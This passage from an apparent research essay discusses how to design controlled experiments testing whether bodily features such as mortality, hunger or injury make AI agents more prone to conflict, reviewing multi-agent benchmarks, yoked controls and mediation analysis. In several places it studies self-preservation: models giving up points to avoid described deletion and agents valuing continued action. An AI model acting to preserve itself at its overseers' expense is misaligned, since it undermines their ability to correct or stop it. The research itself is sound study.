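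Experimenters can also state background facts they want to keep equal, for example that the other agent has never attacked anyone. Dafoe and colleagues found that stating such facts made the groups' beliefs about those facts and closely related features more similar, but not their beliefs about other features. Stating facts can even make some differences between groups larger. Models may also pay too much attention to the extra facts. When Gui and Toubia stated a competing product's price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more. Similarly, telling an agent that its neighbour has never attacked may make it start to think about attacks.

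Asking the model what it believed can reveal differences that the other controls missed. The experimenter could ask both groups how likely it was that the neighbour had attacked before, and whether the text seemed to be a story or a test. But the answer is also generated text, and may be a rationalisation of what the model has just done. Asking before the attack would avoid that problem but might put the idea of an attack into the prompt. Because the agent is software, the experimenter can copy the run just before the agent moves, question one copy and let the other continue. This requires extra runs, and the answers still may not reflect what led the other copy to act.

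#### Letting a coin decide

Dafoe and colleagues also tried describing a chance event that determined the feature under study. In their scenario, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the president survived and the country remained a democracy. This made background beliefs much more similar between the groups than stating extra facts did, although some differences remained.

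For the grid, every agent could read that a fair coin decides whether agents at zero stop for good or carry on, and then read how the coin landed. Both groups would see almost the same words, and neither would have reason to think that its neighbour was more aggressive. The experimenter should actually toss the coin, and should state the odds because Dafoe and colleagues suspected that vague odds had caused problems in a similar scenario about a childcare lottery.

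Telling the model about the coin reveals that somebody has arranged the game, which may lead the model to treat it as a test. It also limits how widely the result applies, since agents may react differently to a death rule set by chance than to one that seems part of the world. Comparing runs with and without the story about the coin would show how much the story changes behaviour.

### External and internal embodiment

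Changing the words and the rule does not show what happens inside the model. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) discuss models that process images or video as well as text. They distinguish external embodiment, which concerns interaction with the physical or simulated world, from internal embodiment, which they define as the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. A robot arm controlled by a language model has external embodiment. To have internal embodiment, the system would also have to track something like its energy or temperature and regulate it over time.

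They argue that nearly all work on these models has concerned external embodiment. They note that a model can write in the style of a Victorian poet without estimating any internal state. It could play a starving castaway in the same way.

The counter on the grid creates functional embodiment when it can stop the agent, but probably not internal embodiment in this sense. The environment stores the number and prints it in the prompt each turn, and the model has no energy of its own that runs down between turns. An experimenter could get closer to internal embodiment by making low energy reduce the amount of text the model can read or the computation it can use. Kadambi and colleagues want to go further and add feedback loops to the model itself, which probably means changing its architecture and training. The altered model would differ from the original in more than its internal state, so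 the experiment would need a control model with the same architecture and training but a state variable that regulates nothing.

They have not tested whether internal embodiment makes models safer or more cooperative, but they propose benchmarks that could help test this. In one, a model has to keep its energy or temperature stable by resting or finding food, even when this conflicts with its task. In another, agents can affect each other's internal states and are tested on whether they help an agent in distress.

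A model could do well on both tasks by imitating familiar stories about hunger and kindness. Running the same tasks with neutral names for "food" and "distress" would show how much its score depends on those words.

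## Do existing multi-agent benchmarks permit the inference?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The benchmarks that Kadambi and colleagues propose don't exist yet, but many others already have agents that share, compete and fight. Some of these simulate hunger, injury and death, so researchers might look for the effect of having a body in results that are already published.

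That requires two versions of a world that differ in a bodily component and in nothing else that could cause conflict. Six questions test for this:

- Does a component of embodiment, such as running costs or death, differ between the two versions?
- Is the supply of each resource the same, relative to what the agents need?
- Does the same conduct earn the same payoff?
- Can agents recognise, remember and meet each other again equally well?
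- Do agents have the same actions, including the same ways to attack?
- Do agents read the same wording, apart from what a true description of the rule requires?

The table applies the questions to five benchmarks. A "no" to even one question leaves a rival explanation for any difference in conflict. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) describes more than 50 small games for learning agents, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) rebuilds some of them to run much faster. Neural MMO is a survival world modelled on online role-playing games, and Concordia is Google DeepMind's library for simulating groups of language-model agents. Emergence World is the set of virtual towns in which Emergence AI changed only the model. None of the five includes a ready-made test of a bodily component, so each row examines a comparison that someone might be tempted to make.

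| Benchmark and comparison | Body differs? | Same supply? | Same payoffs? | Same identity and memory? | Same actions? | Same wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot: Clean Up against Territory | Yes, a hit player is out for 50 steps in one game, and two hits remove a player for good in the other | No, apples in one and paintable walls in the other | No, removing a player in Territory also frees its walls | No, groups of seven against groups of five or nine | No, cleaning in one and painting in the other | Yes, agents see only pixels |
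| SocialJax: selfish against shared rewards | No, the rules of the world stay the same | Yes, the same map and regrowth | No, the reward is what changes | Yes, if both groups use the same network setup | Yes | Yes, agents see only a grid of numbers |
| Neural MMO: hunger and thirst on against off | Yes, a user can change the loss rates | No, agents without hunger need less food | No, by default the only penalty is for dying, and starving is one way to die | Partly, agents that can't starve may live longer and meet more often | Yes, if combat stays on in both | Yes, agents get no written instructions |
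| Concordia: an injury added to the story | Only if the injury has an effect | Only if code keeps count of the resource | Only if code awards the points | Yes, if names and memories stay the same | Not reliably, a language model rules on each attempt | No, the added text is the treatment |
| Emergence World: one model against another | No, agents in every town had the same needs | Yes, at the start | Yes, the same rules for earning energy | Yes, at the start | Yes | Yes, the same roles |

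Emergence World does well on every question except the one about the body. It could test the effects of mortality if the company ran two towns with the same model, one where agents that ran out of energy stopped permanently and one where they only waited for a recharge.

### Neural MMO: a setting for hunger

Neural MMO comes closest to a test that a user could run by changing settings. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that lose food and water at every step. They start to lose health when either runs out and recover when they are well fed and hydrated. Food is limited, and water is unlimited but available at only a few pools. Agents can also attack each other at close range, from a distance or by magic. Users can set how fast food, water and health fall, and can enable foraging without combat.

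By default, an agent gets −1 for dying and 0 for everything else. Suarez and colleagues trained agents on small maps with only this penalty, and one of the trained populations averaged 1.00 kills per agent. This result doesn't show whether mortality caused the killing, because all the agents could starve and there was no comparison group that couldn't.

Agents that couldn't die at all would make a poor control group. They would score 0 whatever they did, so they would have no reason to learn anything, and their peacefulness would be uninformative. Switching off only starvation would leave agents a reason to avoid being killed, but it would also remove most of their reason to want food. If attacks then became rarer, the cause could be the end of the food shortage.

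Two studies have already used parts of this design for other purposes. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) kept combat but removed death by starvation so that every episode would last equally long. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disabled combat but let agents die of hunger or thirst. We would learn little about starvation by comparing the two, because agents in the first study shared food and water with their team, whereas those in the second competed to be the first to collect five units of food or the last one alive.

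The reward in the teams study would be useful in a proper comparison, because it doesn't depend on death. Let *m* be the smaller of an agent's stores of food and water. Whenever *m* rises, the agent earns

*r* = *m*(now) − *m*(one step earlier),

and it earns nothing when *m* falls. An agent with 8 units of food and 3 of water gains 2 points by drinking 2 units and nothing by eating. Mortal and immortal agents could both learn from this rule.

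Another option is to give agents tasks. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) describes a version that awards points for completed tasks, and *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a contest in which each of 128 agents received a task at the start of an episode. The tasks need to be chosen carefully, because some would reward the conflict under study. The achievement system that Suarez and colleagues describe, for example, can reward an agent for defeating three other players.

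A user could therefore test the effect of starvation by giving two groups the same reward for keeping their stores full and allowing both to attack. Stores of food and water would fall at the same rate in both groups, but an empty store would damage health in only one. Apart from that danger, both groups would have the same reason to gather. If the group that can't starve still gathers less, the user can also run that group with a smaller food supply to see how much of the difference in attacks comes from scarcity.

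### Melting Pot: many bodies in many games

Several Melting Pot games have rules that mimic hunger, fatigue or injury. In Fruit Market, players lose stamina when their hunger meter reaches zero. In Daycare, a child that hasn't eaten for 200 steps is out of the game for 100, and its parent can't earn anything during that time. In Predator-Prey, both species tire when they run, and a player that gets eaten returns after 200 steps. But the games also differ in almost every other way, so comparing them by severity of injury would not show what effect injury has.

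Territory is a better starting point because death is permanent in it. Players earn points by painting walls in their own colour. Two hits from a beam remove a player for the rest of the game, and all its walls become free to claim. Changing one line of code would let players return after 50 steps, but this would also change how much an attacker can gain, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of permanent death.

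Suppose an attacker removes a neighbour with 1,000 steps left and immediately paints ten of its walls. The paint takes 25 steps to dry, and each wall then earns about 0.01 points a step. If the neighbour never returns, the attacker gains about 10 × 0.01 × 975 = 97.5 points. If the neighbour returns after 50 steps and immediately repaints all ten, the attacker gains only about 10 × 0.01 × 25 = 2.5 points. Permanent death makes the attack 39 times as profitable in this example, so even agents indifferent to their own death would have more reason to attack.

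To deal with this, the user could lock a removed player's walls until the player returns or the game ends. An attacker would then gain no walls from its victim in either version. Permanent removal would still protect the attacker from revenge, but that advantage comes from death itself. Each group would need training under its own rule, because a trained network can learn about a rule change only by playing under the new rule.

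Melting Pot is well suited to measuring how an agent's partners affect its behaviour. Its tests place trained agents in a game they know, with partners they have not met before. In one version of the apple game Commons Harvest, the partners readily fire their beams, while in another they never do because their training penalised it. The map, the rules and the agents under test stay the same. Testing the effect of embodiment would require keeping the same kinds of partners and changing one rule.

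### What the scores leave out

Even a well-matched pair of worlds can't show whether embodiment causes conflict if the score doesn't measure conflict. Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test, which can be high whether they cooperate with other players or attack them. In Clean Up, a group can score well by keeping a river clean so that apples grow. In one Territory test, the other players do nothing, and Agapiou and colleagues point out that an agent can do very well by removing them all and claiming every wall.

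Rescaling the scores doesn't solve this. Agapiou and colleagues convert them to a range from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best:

(agent's reward − worst reward) / (best reward − worst reward).

In Coins, when one player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents that moved at random did so badly that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In a hypothetical example where the random agent scores −100 and the best agent scores 10, rescaling these scores to 0 and 1 gives an agent with 0 points a score of 100 / 110, or about 0.91.

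SocialJax adds a separate measure of cooperation for each game, but these measures can mislead too. In Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map. Perolat and colleagues found that apples had more time to grow back when agents kept knocking each other out, so a violent group could score well on cooperation. A study of conflict would need to count hits as well.

A user could also check whether a bodily rule changes the payoffs by drawing Guo and colleagues' plot with and without the rule. The plot shows the average reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. Fear means that defecting earns a higher average reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

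For example, suppose defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating no matter what the others do. After the user adds lasting injuries, that advantage might rise to 4 points when nobody else cooperates and stay at 1 when everybody does. The injuries would then have strengthened the fear incentive. If the agents defected more often, the change in payoffs could explain the increase without any further effect of having a body.

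### Concordia: when the story is also the rule

In Concordia, agents describe their intended actions in words, and a language model called the game master determines what happens. If the story gives an agent a broken leg, reading about the injury may make the agent more cautious. The game master may also determine that the agent is too slow to escape. One sentence can thus change both the description of a body and what the body can do, and the second change may vary in size from run to run.

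An experimenter could separate the two by writing the effect in ordinary code, for example by making one move in four fail. The game master would describe the outcome but couldn't alter it. The experimenter could then vary the story and the code separately, as in the earlier example with "life energy" and "account balance".

### Comparing one benchmark with another

The kills in Neural MMO and the absence of attacks in GovSim, a fishing simulation, don't show that bodies make agents violent. Agents can starve only in Neural MMO, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too. GovSim offers no way to attack, and its agents are language models that make at most twelve monthly decisions. The Neural MMO agents learned from a penalty for dying and act at every step of a much longer game.

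The observed difference combines the effects of the body, the model, the time horizon, the available actions and the incentives, along with any interactions between them, and a single number isn't enough to separate these effects. More benchmarks won't help as long as the grid worlds contain armed agents trained from scratch and the text games contain unarmed language models, because those features would still vary together.

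Benchmarks that break this pattern are more useful. OpenSocialJax, for instance, places language-model agents in a grid world and gives them a beam. Comparing them with learning agents in the same world would remove some of the differences. But to isolate the effect of a bodily component, researchers would still have to vary that component while keeping the same kind of agent.

The designers of these benchmarks can fairly reply that they had a different aim. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the suite, states that its aim is to assess and compare learning algorithms. Games that differ in many ways at once suit this aim, because an algorithm that does well in all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. Agapiou and colleagues also hope that simulated societies will help researchers anticipate the social consequences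 of AI, but researchers usually use the suite to compare algorithms in the same game.

SocialJax also makes it much faster to repeat a game with and without one bodily rule. Guo and colleagues report that it trains agents at least 50 times as fast as Melting Pot 2.0 on the same machine.

### Studies that compare bodies but measure people

Research on human-robot interaction does compare agents with and without bodies directly. *The Dark Side of Embodiment* (Correia, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) had people play a game in a band with two artificial partners. In each round, each player improved either their instrument, which helped the band succeed, or their marketing, which increased their own profit. If the band failed, everyone lost their profits. One partner always chose the instrument and the other always chose marketing. The partners were either two robots in the room or two names on a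 screen with speech bubbles.

People made the cooperative choice 2.40 times out of 4 on average with the robots and 2.44 times with the disembodied partners. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.57), but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 0.40 fewer cooperative choices with the robots to 0.32 more.

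Having a body seemed to affect how people judged their partners. When asked which partner they would choose for future games, 97.6% of people with disembodied partners picked the cooperative one, compared with 78.6% of those with robots. Correia and colleagues suggest that the robots' social behaviour distracted people from how selfishly or generously the robots played.

But the two groups differed in more than the partners' bodies. The robots moved, looked at people and showed emotions, while the disembodied partners produced only text. The 70 people who played with robots took part in person at an energy company, where a researcher explained the game. The others took part online and read a tutorial. The researchers kept only the 41 of 89 online participants who passed attention checks, but kept all 70 people in the robot group. The online group may therefore have been unusually attentive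 and noticed the partners' strategies more easily. Correia and colleagues doubt that the change of setting mattered, citing earlier studies in which online and laboratory samples gave comparable results, but their own experiment can't test this.

Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch (2024), in *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design*, kept the setting the same. They had 150 students negotiate with GPT-4, which played a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. Some students exchanged text with it, while others heard its words from an animated Black man with a voice and facial expressions. The body therefore also gave the agent an apparent gender and race, whereas the text version concealed gender.

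The body had no significant effect on the points people earned, but men and women reacted differently to it. On a seven-point scale of satisfaction with the negotiation, women averaged 4.69 with the embodied seller and 5.12 with the text version, while men averaged 5.33 with the embodied seller and 4.89 with the text version. The sample was 62% women and 38% men, so these opposite effects largely cancel out, and the body's average effect on satisfaction is about −0.1 on the scale. Hale and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reactions came from the body itself or from its gender, and they plan to vary the gender.

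Two older experiments show how much one part of a bundle can matter. As Correia and colleagues recount, Jung and Lee compared the robot dog AIBO with a virtual copy. When the robot responded to touch and the copy to mouse clicks, people rated the robot as more socially present. When neither responded, they rated the virtual dog higher. Either experiment alone would have led to a misleading conclusion about bodies in general.

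The same risk applies to conflict between artificial agents, but these studies can't show whether a body changes an agent's own behaviour. Correia and colleagues fixed the robots' choices in advance, so the robots could not have become more selfish or more generous. In Hale and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 wrote its own messages, but it worked the same way with or without a face, and nothing that happened to the face could impair it. They report that the body had no significant effect on how positive GPT-4's messages were. However, their test statistic, 6.66, would normally correspond to *p* ≈ 0.01, so one of the published figures is probably wrong. Even if there was a difference, it may only have reflected what people wrote, since they used less positive language with the embodied seller.

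The experimenters could adapt their negotiation to measure the agent's behaviour. For example, they could make a customer's complaint reduce the number of messages the seller had left, tell GPT-4 about this rule, and keep the display the same for everyone. They could then count how often GPT-4 threatened the customer or tried to prevent a complaint, and compare this with a version in which complaints had no effect on the seller.

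## How can two agents be matched so that only the body differs?

In the adapted negotiation, the experimenter would change one rule and keep the model and the display the same. Changing only one thing is harder when two agents can kill each other, because a rule about death also changes what an attack is worth, when the agents receive points and whether the victim can retaliate.

The comparison starts with two arms, or groups of runs, that have identical rules. The experimenter uses the same version of the same model with the same settings in both arms, and tells it to score as many points as it can. Agents in both arms see the same things, including how much the other agent has left, and have the same choice of waiting, sending a message or attacking. The experimenter then switches on one bodily rule in one arm.

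The partner's behaviour also has to stay the same. If both agents are copies of one model, a new rule about death changes how the partner behaves too, and the agent under study may attack more only because its partner has become more threatening. A scripted partner that attacks with a fixed probability at each step rules out that explanation. An agent may also attack because it can die, or hold back because its partner can, so an experimenter can separate these effects by making only the agent mortal in some runs and only the partner mortal in others.

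### Making an attack worth the same

The two-agent trial by Masumori and Ikegami is a useful starting point, but it needs a goal. Suppose each agent starts with 20 energy, spends 1 per step and earns 1 point for each step it survives, and there is no food. If neither attacks, both live for 20 steps and score 20. If one kills the other at the start, it takes the victim's 20 energy, lives for 40 steps and scores 40, while the victim scores 0.

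In the control arm, nobody dies. Each agent starts with 20 points, and the same action moves the other agent's 20 points to the attacker. If both agents attack at once, a coin toss decides whose attack succeeds. The expected scores are then the same in both arms:

| | The other agent waits | The other agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 20 | 0 |
| Agent attacks | 40 | 20 |

If the mortal agents attack more often than the control agents, the difference can't be due to the size of the gain or the size of the possible loss.

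But an agent that cares only about points should attack in both arms, because attacking is worth 20 more points than waiting, whatever the other agent does. Both attack rates could then reach 100%, which would hide any effect of death. The experimenter can avoid this by deducting *c* points for each attack. Attacking is then worth 20 − *c* more points than waiting, so an agent that cares only about points stops attacking when *c* exceeds 20.

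Running both arms with several different point penalties for attacking would show the penalty at which each group stops attacking. If the control agents stopped at about 20 points and the mortal agents at 26, something about death would be adding the equivalent of 6 points to the motive for attacking. If the mortal agents stopped at 12, killing would deter them by the equivalent of 8 points more than taking points does.

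### What the payoffs leave unmatched

The points still arrive at different times. A mortal attacker earns its extra 20 points one at a time in steps 21 to 40, whereas the control attacker gets them at once. If a learning agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, the delayed points are worth about 15 at the start. In the mortal arm, the value of an attack also falls as the victim uses up its energy. After ten steps, killing the victim brings 10 energy, but a control attack would still bring 20 points.

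Both problems go away if each control agent gets a queue of 20 payments, one per step, instead of a lump sum, and an attack moves whatever is left in the victim's queue to the end of the attacker's.

Retaliation is harder to match, because a robbed agent can still strike back and a dead one can't. Suppose a control agent takes its neighbour's whole queue at the start and receives one payment. The neighbour then takes the remaining 39 payments, and the first attacker finishes with 1 point instead of 40. Control agents that foresee this have a reason to hold back that mortal agents lack.

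The experimenter can disable attacks for both agents after the first successful one. This changes nothing in the mortal arm, where the survivor has nobody left to attack. The agents need to know the rule in advance, because an agent that expects retaliation may hold back even if retaliation is impossible. A robbed agent could still send complaints or threats, so messages should also stop after the first successful attack.

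The experiment is meant to keep the finality of death as a difference between the agents, but its side effects need matching. Nobody can revive a dead agent by giving it energy, so nobody should be able to refill a robbed agent's queue. In this game, the control agents' earnings end when the mortal agents' do, so both groups have the same shortened horizon. If agents meet repeatedly, the chance of another round would also need the adjustment described earlier.

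After these changes, an attack at the start gives a mortal agent 20 more steps of life and 20 more points. An attacker in the control arm gets the same points but no extra steps, because it would have kept taking turns anyway. A higher attack rate in the mortal arm could therefore mean that agents value the extra steps for their own sake, if the wording controls rule out a reaction to the word "die".

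### Freezing an agent or restoring a copy

The attacked agent in the mortal arm stops acting permanently. In a frozen arm, an agent that runs out of energy, through attack or starvation, instead stands still for 40 steps and then takes turns again. Comparing the frozen arm with the control shows the effect of being put out of action temporarily, and comparing it with the mortal arm shows the effect of permanence.

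The returning agent must have no reward left to earn. Otherwise it would lose less than a dead agent, and the comparison would mix the effects of permanence and the size of the loss, as it did in Territory, the wall-painting game.

Christov-Moore and colleagues treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, measured by the time and energy needed to undo a change. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, smashing the jar is not, and entering a terminal state is infinitely irreversible. Experimenters could therefore freeze agents for 10, 100 or 1,000 steps in different runs. If attack rates move steadily towards those of the mortal arm as freezes get longer, agents are treating death as a very long freeze. If attack rates barely change with freeze length but differ sharply in the mortal arm, the permanence of death seems to matter in itself.

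In a restorable arm of the experiment, an attacked agent dies, but the program starts a saved copy of it, which also can't earn anything more. This tests whether ending one running agent matters when an equivalent one continues. The copy has to include the agent's memory up to its last step. An older copy might not remember who attacked the original, and that memory loss could also affect the results.

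For language-model agents, this arm also tests whether the prompt's wording affects the results. A language model usually does nothing between turns, so freezing an agent is almost the same as restoring it from a complete copy. In both cases, the program stops calling the model and later calls it again with the same record. If a model attacks more often in one of these arms than in the other, the likely cause is how the prompt described freezing and restoring.

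### Replaying one agent's losses to another

Embodied agents may also behave differently because of what has happened to them. A yoked control gives a bodiless agent the same sequence of gains and losses as an embodied one. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes a yoked design for students, in which one member of each pair gets help fitted to their needs and the other gets the same help whether or not they need it. A difference in results then comes from fitting the help to the student rather than from the help itself.

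On the grid, the experimenter would record every change in an embodied agent's energy and replay it to a bodiless agent as a change in points. If the bodiless agent attacked as often as the embodied one, the sequence of gains and losses would be enough to explain the attacks.

Yoking also removes the agent's control over its losses. The embodied agent can reduce them by eating or getting out of the way, but the yoked agent cannot. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes rats that received shocks they could control, yoked rats that received the same shocks without control, and rats that received none. When all of them could later control the shocks, the rats that had already had control learned faster than those that had never been shocked, while the yoked rats failed to learn. A lack of control can therefore have a lasting effect separate from that of the shocks themselves.

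A better design replays the same record to two agents. One stops when its recorded energy reaches zero, and the other only loses points. Neither can influence its losses, so lack of control can't explain a difference between them.

#### Biased pairs and poor learners

Yoking can also create a difference where none exists. *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons* (Cormier, 1974) tested an argument for this by the psychologist Russell Church. Suppose fast learners need 2 hits to learn to keep their distance and slow learners need 8. Agents that can avoid hits keep getting them until they have learned, so they all learn. A slow agent yoked to a fast one gets only 2 hits and doesn't learn. If half the agents are slow and the pairs are random, this happens in a quarter of pairs, so only 75% of the yoked agents learn even though control itself has no effect on learning.

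Cormier concluded from three experiments on eyeblink responses, with 228 rabbits in all, that this kind of bias explained the differences between yoked and unyoked animals. Software can avoid this bias because the yoked agent can be an exact copy of its partner. But the copy may at first behave exactly as the original did, so that the replayed losses fit its behaviour by coincidence. The yoked arm begins to differ from the original only when the copy behaves differently. The study of scaffolding describes the same risk of coincidence between students with the same needs.

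Copying doesn't solve the matching problem for agents that are still learning. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on video games. In each pair, one agent played and the other learned from the recorded play, using the same data in the same order. The researchers modelled this on a 1963 experiment in which two young animals had the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate vision.

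The passive agents generally learned poorly from data that had been sufficient for their partners. Across 57 Atari games, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In a stricter version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained player, and its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues think that passive agents misjudge actions that rarely occur in the recordings and can't correct these errors by trying the actions themselves.

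A yoked agent on the grid would choose its own moves, so the parallel isn't exact. But it too would learn from events that its own actions didn't cause, and might attack less often simply because it had learned badly. It would be safer to train all the agents normally, stop their learning and then replay the losses.

#### A recording can't respond

Yoking works worst when the losses come from another agent. Suppose the embodied agent took food at step 6 and its neighbour retaliated by hitting it at step 7. The yoked agent would take the same hit even if it had offered food at step 6, and the hit would then look like unprovoked aggression. If the yoked agent had disabled its neighbour at step 5, the recording would still include a hit at step 7 from a neighbour that could no longer strike.

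Agents may or may not notice that a partner is a replay. *Social implications arise in embodied music cognition research* describes a study in which four two-month-old infants looked at their mothers less during a televised replay than during a live video link. Adults don't always react this way. In the first of two studies in *A Minimal Turing Test*, participants judged that both live and recorded human movements came from a person. An experimenter would therefore have to test whether a given model treats a replayed partner like a live one.

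Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005), in *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, avoided the problem by telling people the truth. In their method for repeated games, each person in an ordinary group has a "twin" in another group, whose partners are programs that make the same choices as the person's partners. The twin knows that the partners are programs and that their choices are fixed. A sealed envelope on the desk contains those choices, so the twin can check afterwards that nobody changed them.

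A twin has no reason to be generous to partners whose moves are fixed, and can't influence them. On the grid, an agent that knew its neighbour's moves were fixed couldn't deter it or gain safety by striking first. Any attacks beyond what the points justified would therefore have some cause other than strategy. That is useful to know, but most theories about bodies and conflict concern strategy between agents that respond to each other.

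An experimenter can keep the interaction strategic by giving the neighbour the same rule for responding in both arms, instead of replaying one recording of its actions. For example, a scripted neighbour could answer each attack by hitting back with probability 0.3. The two groups would suffer different losses if they behaved differently, but an attack would carry the same risk of retaliation in both.

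### When matching removes the effect

Mortal agents and their matched controls might attack equally often even if death affects how often agents attack. If death matters only through incentives, perfect matching removes the effect under study, which is the same objection raised earlier to matching the demand for food.

Statisticians deal with this by defining more than one effect. The incentive here is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. The total effect of a body includes any change in incentives that the body brings. The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at the same level *m* in both groups. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as

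CDE(*m*) = E{*Y*(1, *m*) − *Y*(0, *m*)}.

*Y* is 1 if a run contains an attack and 0 if it doesn't. The first number in brackets shows whether the agents have a body, *E* is the average, and *m* is the number of points at stake.

The next table gives invented numbers of runs in 100 that contain an attack.

| | 10 points at stake | 20 points at stake |
|---|---|---|
| No body | 10 | 30 |
| Body | 15 | 40 |

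Suppose that having a body raises the stake from 10 points to 20, and that agents with bodies attack 15 times when playing for 10 points and 40 times when playing for 20, while agents without bodies attack 10 and 30 times. The total effect of having a body is then 40 − 10 = 30 more attacks. The direct effect is 15 − 10 = 5 more attacks if both groups play for 10 points, and 40 − 30 = 10 more if both play for 20. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) point out in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that there is one controlled direct effect for every level of the mediator, which here is the stake. An experimenter who reports a matched comparison therefore has to report the stake both groups played for.

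Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves 25 or 20, depending on the stake, so the remainder is not a single measure of the effect of incentives. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) rejects this subtraction as a definition of the indirect effect, partly because the direct effect can depend on the level chosen.

If only incentives mattered, the two rows of the table would be identical. Giving agents a body would still add 30 − 10 = 20 attacks by raising the stake, but the matched comparison would show no difference.

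A total effect can also hide a direct one. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) discusses a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill reduces clots by preventing pregnancy, and the two effects could cancel out. Mortality might likewise make agents both more willing to strike first and more afraid of retaliation, leaving the number of attacks unchanged.

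#### Which effect a claim needs

The right comparison depends on the claim about embodiment.

| Claim | Effect to estimate |
|---|---|
| Giving agents bodies will lead to more attacks in a certain world | Total effect, with the body free to change the stakes |
| Agents fight to stay alive, beyond anything they gain in points | Direct effect, with the stakes equal |
| Almost any goal gives agents a motive, and a body matters only by adding needs (a version of Omohundro's view) | Both: the total effect may be large, but the direct effect should be near zero |
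| Shared vulnerability leads agents to protect one another (Christov-Moore and colleagues) | Total effect, because agents are supposed to gain by protecting others |

Masumori and Ikegami's claim about a survival instinct is of the second kind, so testing it requires the matched control. In the last row, matching the stakes would make the test unfair because it would remove the mechanism that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose.

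The choice of which effect to measure also depends on practical circumstances. According to *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019), a controlled direct effect is relevant if it would be desirable, feasible and ethical to set the mediator to a certain level for everyone. A company that can guarantee every robot the same power supply would therefore want the direct effect at that level of supply, while one whose robots have to compete for power needs the total effect.

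The partner's reaction can also be a mediator. Pearl describes a firm that is considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor and must estimate what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction. Similarly, an experimenter can make an agent mortal without telling its partner. If mortality increases the agent's attacks only when the partner knows about it, the partner's reaction is probably responsible.

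Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which keeps the mediator at the level it would have had without the treatment. Measuring this directly would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. With software, the experimenter could run an agent without a body and record the stake at every step, then return to the saved starting point and run the agent again with a body and the recorded stakes. But as with yoking, the recorded stakes no longer fit the situation once another agent responds to something that didn't happen in the first run.

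#### Splitting death into parts

Robins and colleagues suggest dividing the treatment instead of holding the mediator fixed. Cigarettes normally deliver nicotine together with other toxins. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could show what the other toxins do on their own.

An agent that dies stops acting and also loses its future points. In the matched control, an attacked agent loses those points but keeps acting. An "insured" arm could isolate the effect of no longer acting. An attacked agent would never act again, but its remaining points would still count towards its score. The experimenter would give the attacker the usual 20 points, so that attacking stayed equally profitable. An agent that cared only about its own points would have no reason to avoid being attacked in this arm. If it gave up points to avoid an attack anyway, it would seem to object to the end of acting itself.

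### Checking that agents value the points

All these comparisons assume that the agents act to earn points. A perfect reinforcement learner should behave the same way in two arms that match in everything that affects its reward, so the experimenter can use learning agents to test the match. If the agents attack more often in one arm, either the arms still differ in something that affects reward or one version of the game is harder to learn.

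For a language-model agent, a point is only a number in the prompt. Defections in CoopEval when agents met only once suggest that some models act on such numbers, but some models also gave up points to avoid pain or deletion that was only described in words. The model may therefore not treat the two arms in the example as equal, even though the designer gave them equal payoffs.

Before the main experiment, the experimenter can check whether the agent prefers more points by offering it a choice between 5 points and 3 with no other agent present. The experimenter can then vary the gain from an attack in the control arm, for example between 0, 10 and 40 points. If the agent attacks equally often at every level, its attacks don't depend on points, and equal points won't make the arms comparable.

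Human players often misread payoffs too. Cotten and colleagues reviewed five estimates of how much of people's giving in public goods games comes from confusion about the rules. Four of the estimates were about half, and the fifth was no more than 17.5%. Their evidence includes people who gave to computer partners that received no payoff. An equivalent test for agents would give them the option to attack a scripted target that has nothing to lose, without earning any points for it. An agent that attacks such a target has probably misunderstood the game or is following a story about what armed agents do.

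Finally, the experimenter should check whether the agent values continuing to act. The experimenter could offer it either 15 points with an immediate stop or 10 points spread over the next ten steps. If it takes the 10 points, the experimenter should repeat the choice with no stop in either option, to rule out a simple preference for small, regular rewards. An agent that gives up 5 points only when the alternative is to stop seems to value the extra steps. The experimenter shouldn't offset this preference by adding 5 points to the control arm, because it is part of what the matched comparison is meant to detect.

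## How should the factors be crossed, conflict measured and runs counted?

Comparing two matched experimental arms can show what one bodily rule does in one setting. The same rule might have a different effect when food is plentiful, when agents can recognise each other or when the prompt describes them in different wording. A factorial design tests for such differences by varying several factors in combination.

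Suppose an experimenter crosses vulnerability with scarcity. Half of the agents take damage when hit, and the other half don't. Half of each group has too little food. The table gives invented percentages of episodes (complete runs of the game) that contain an attack.

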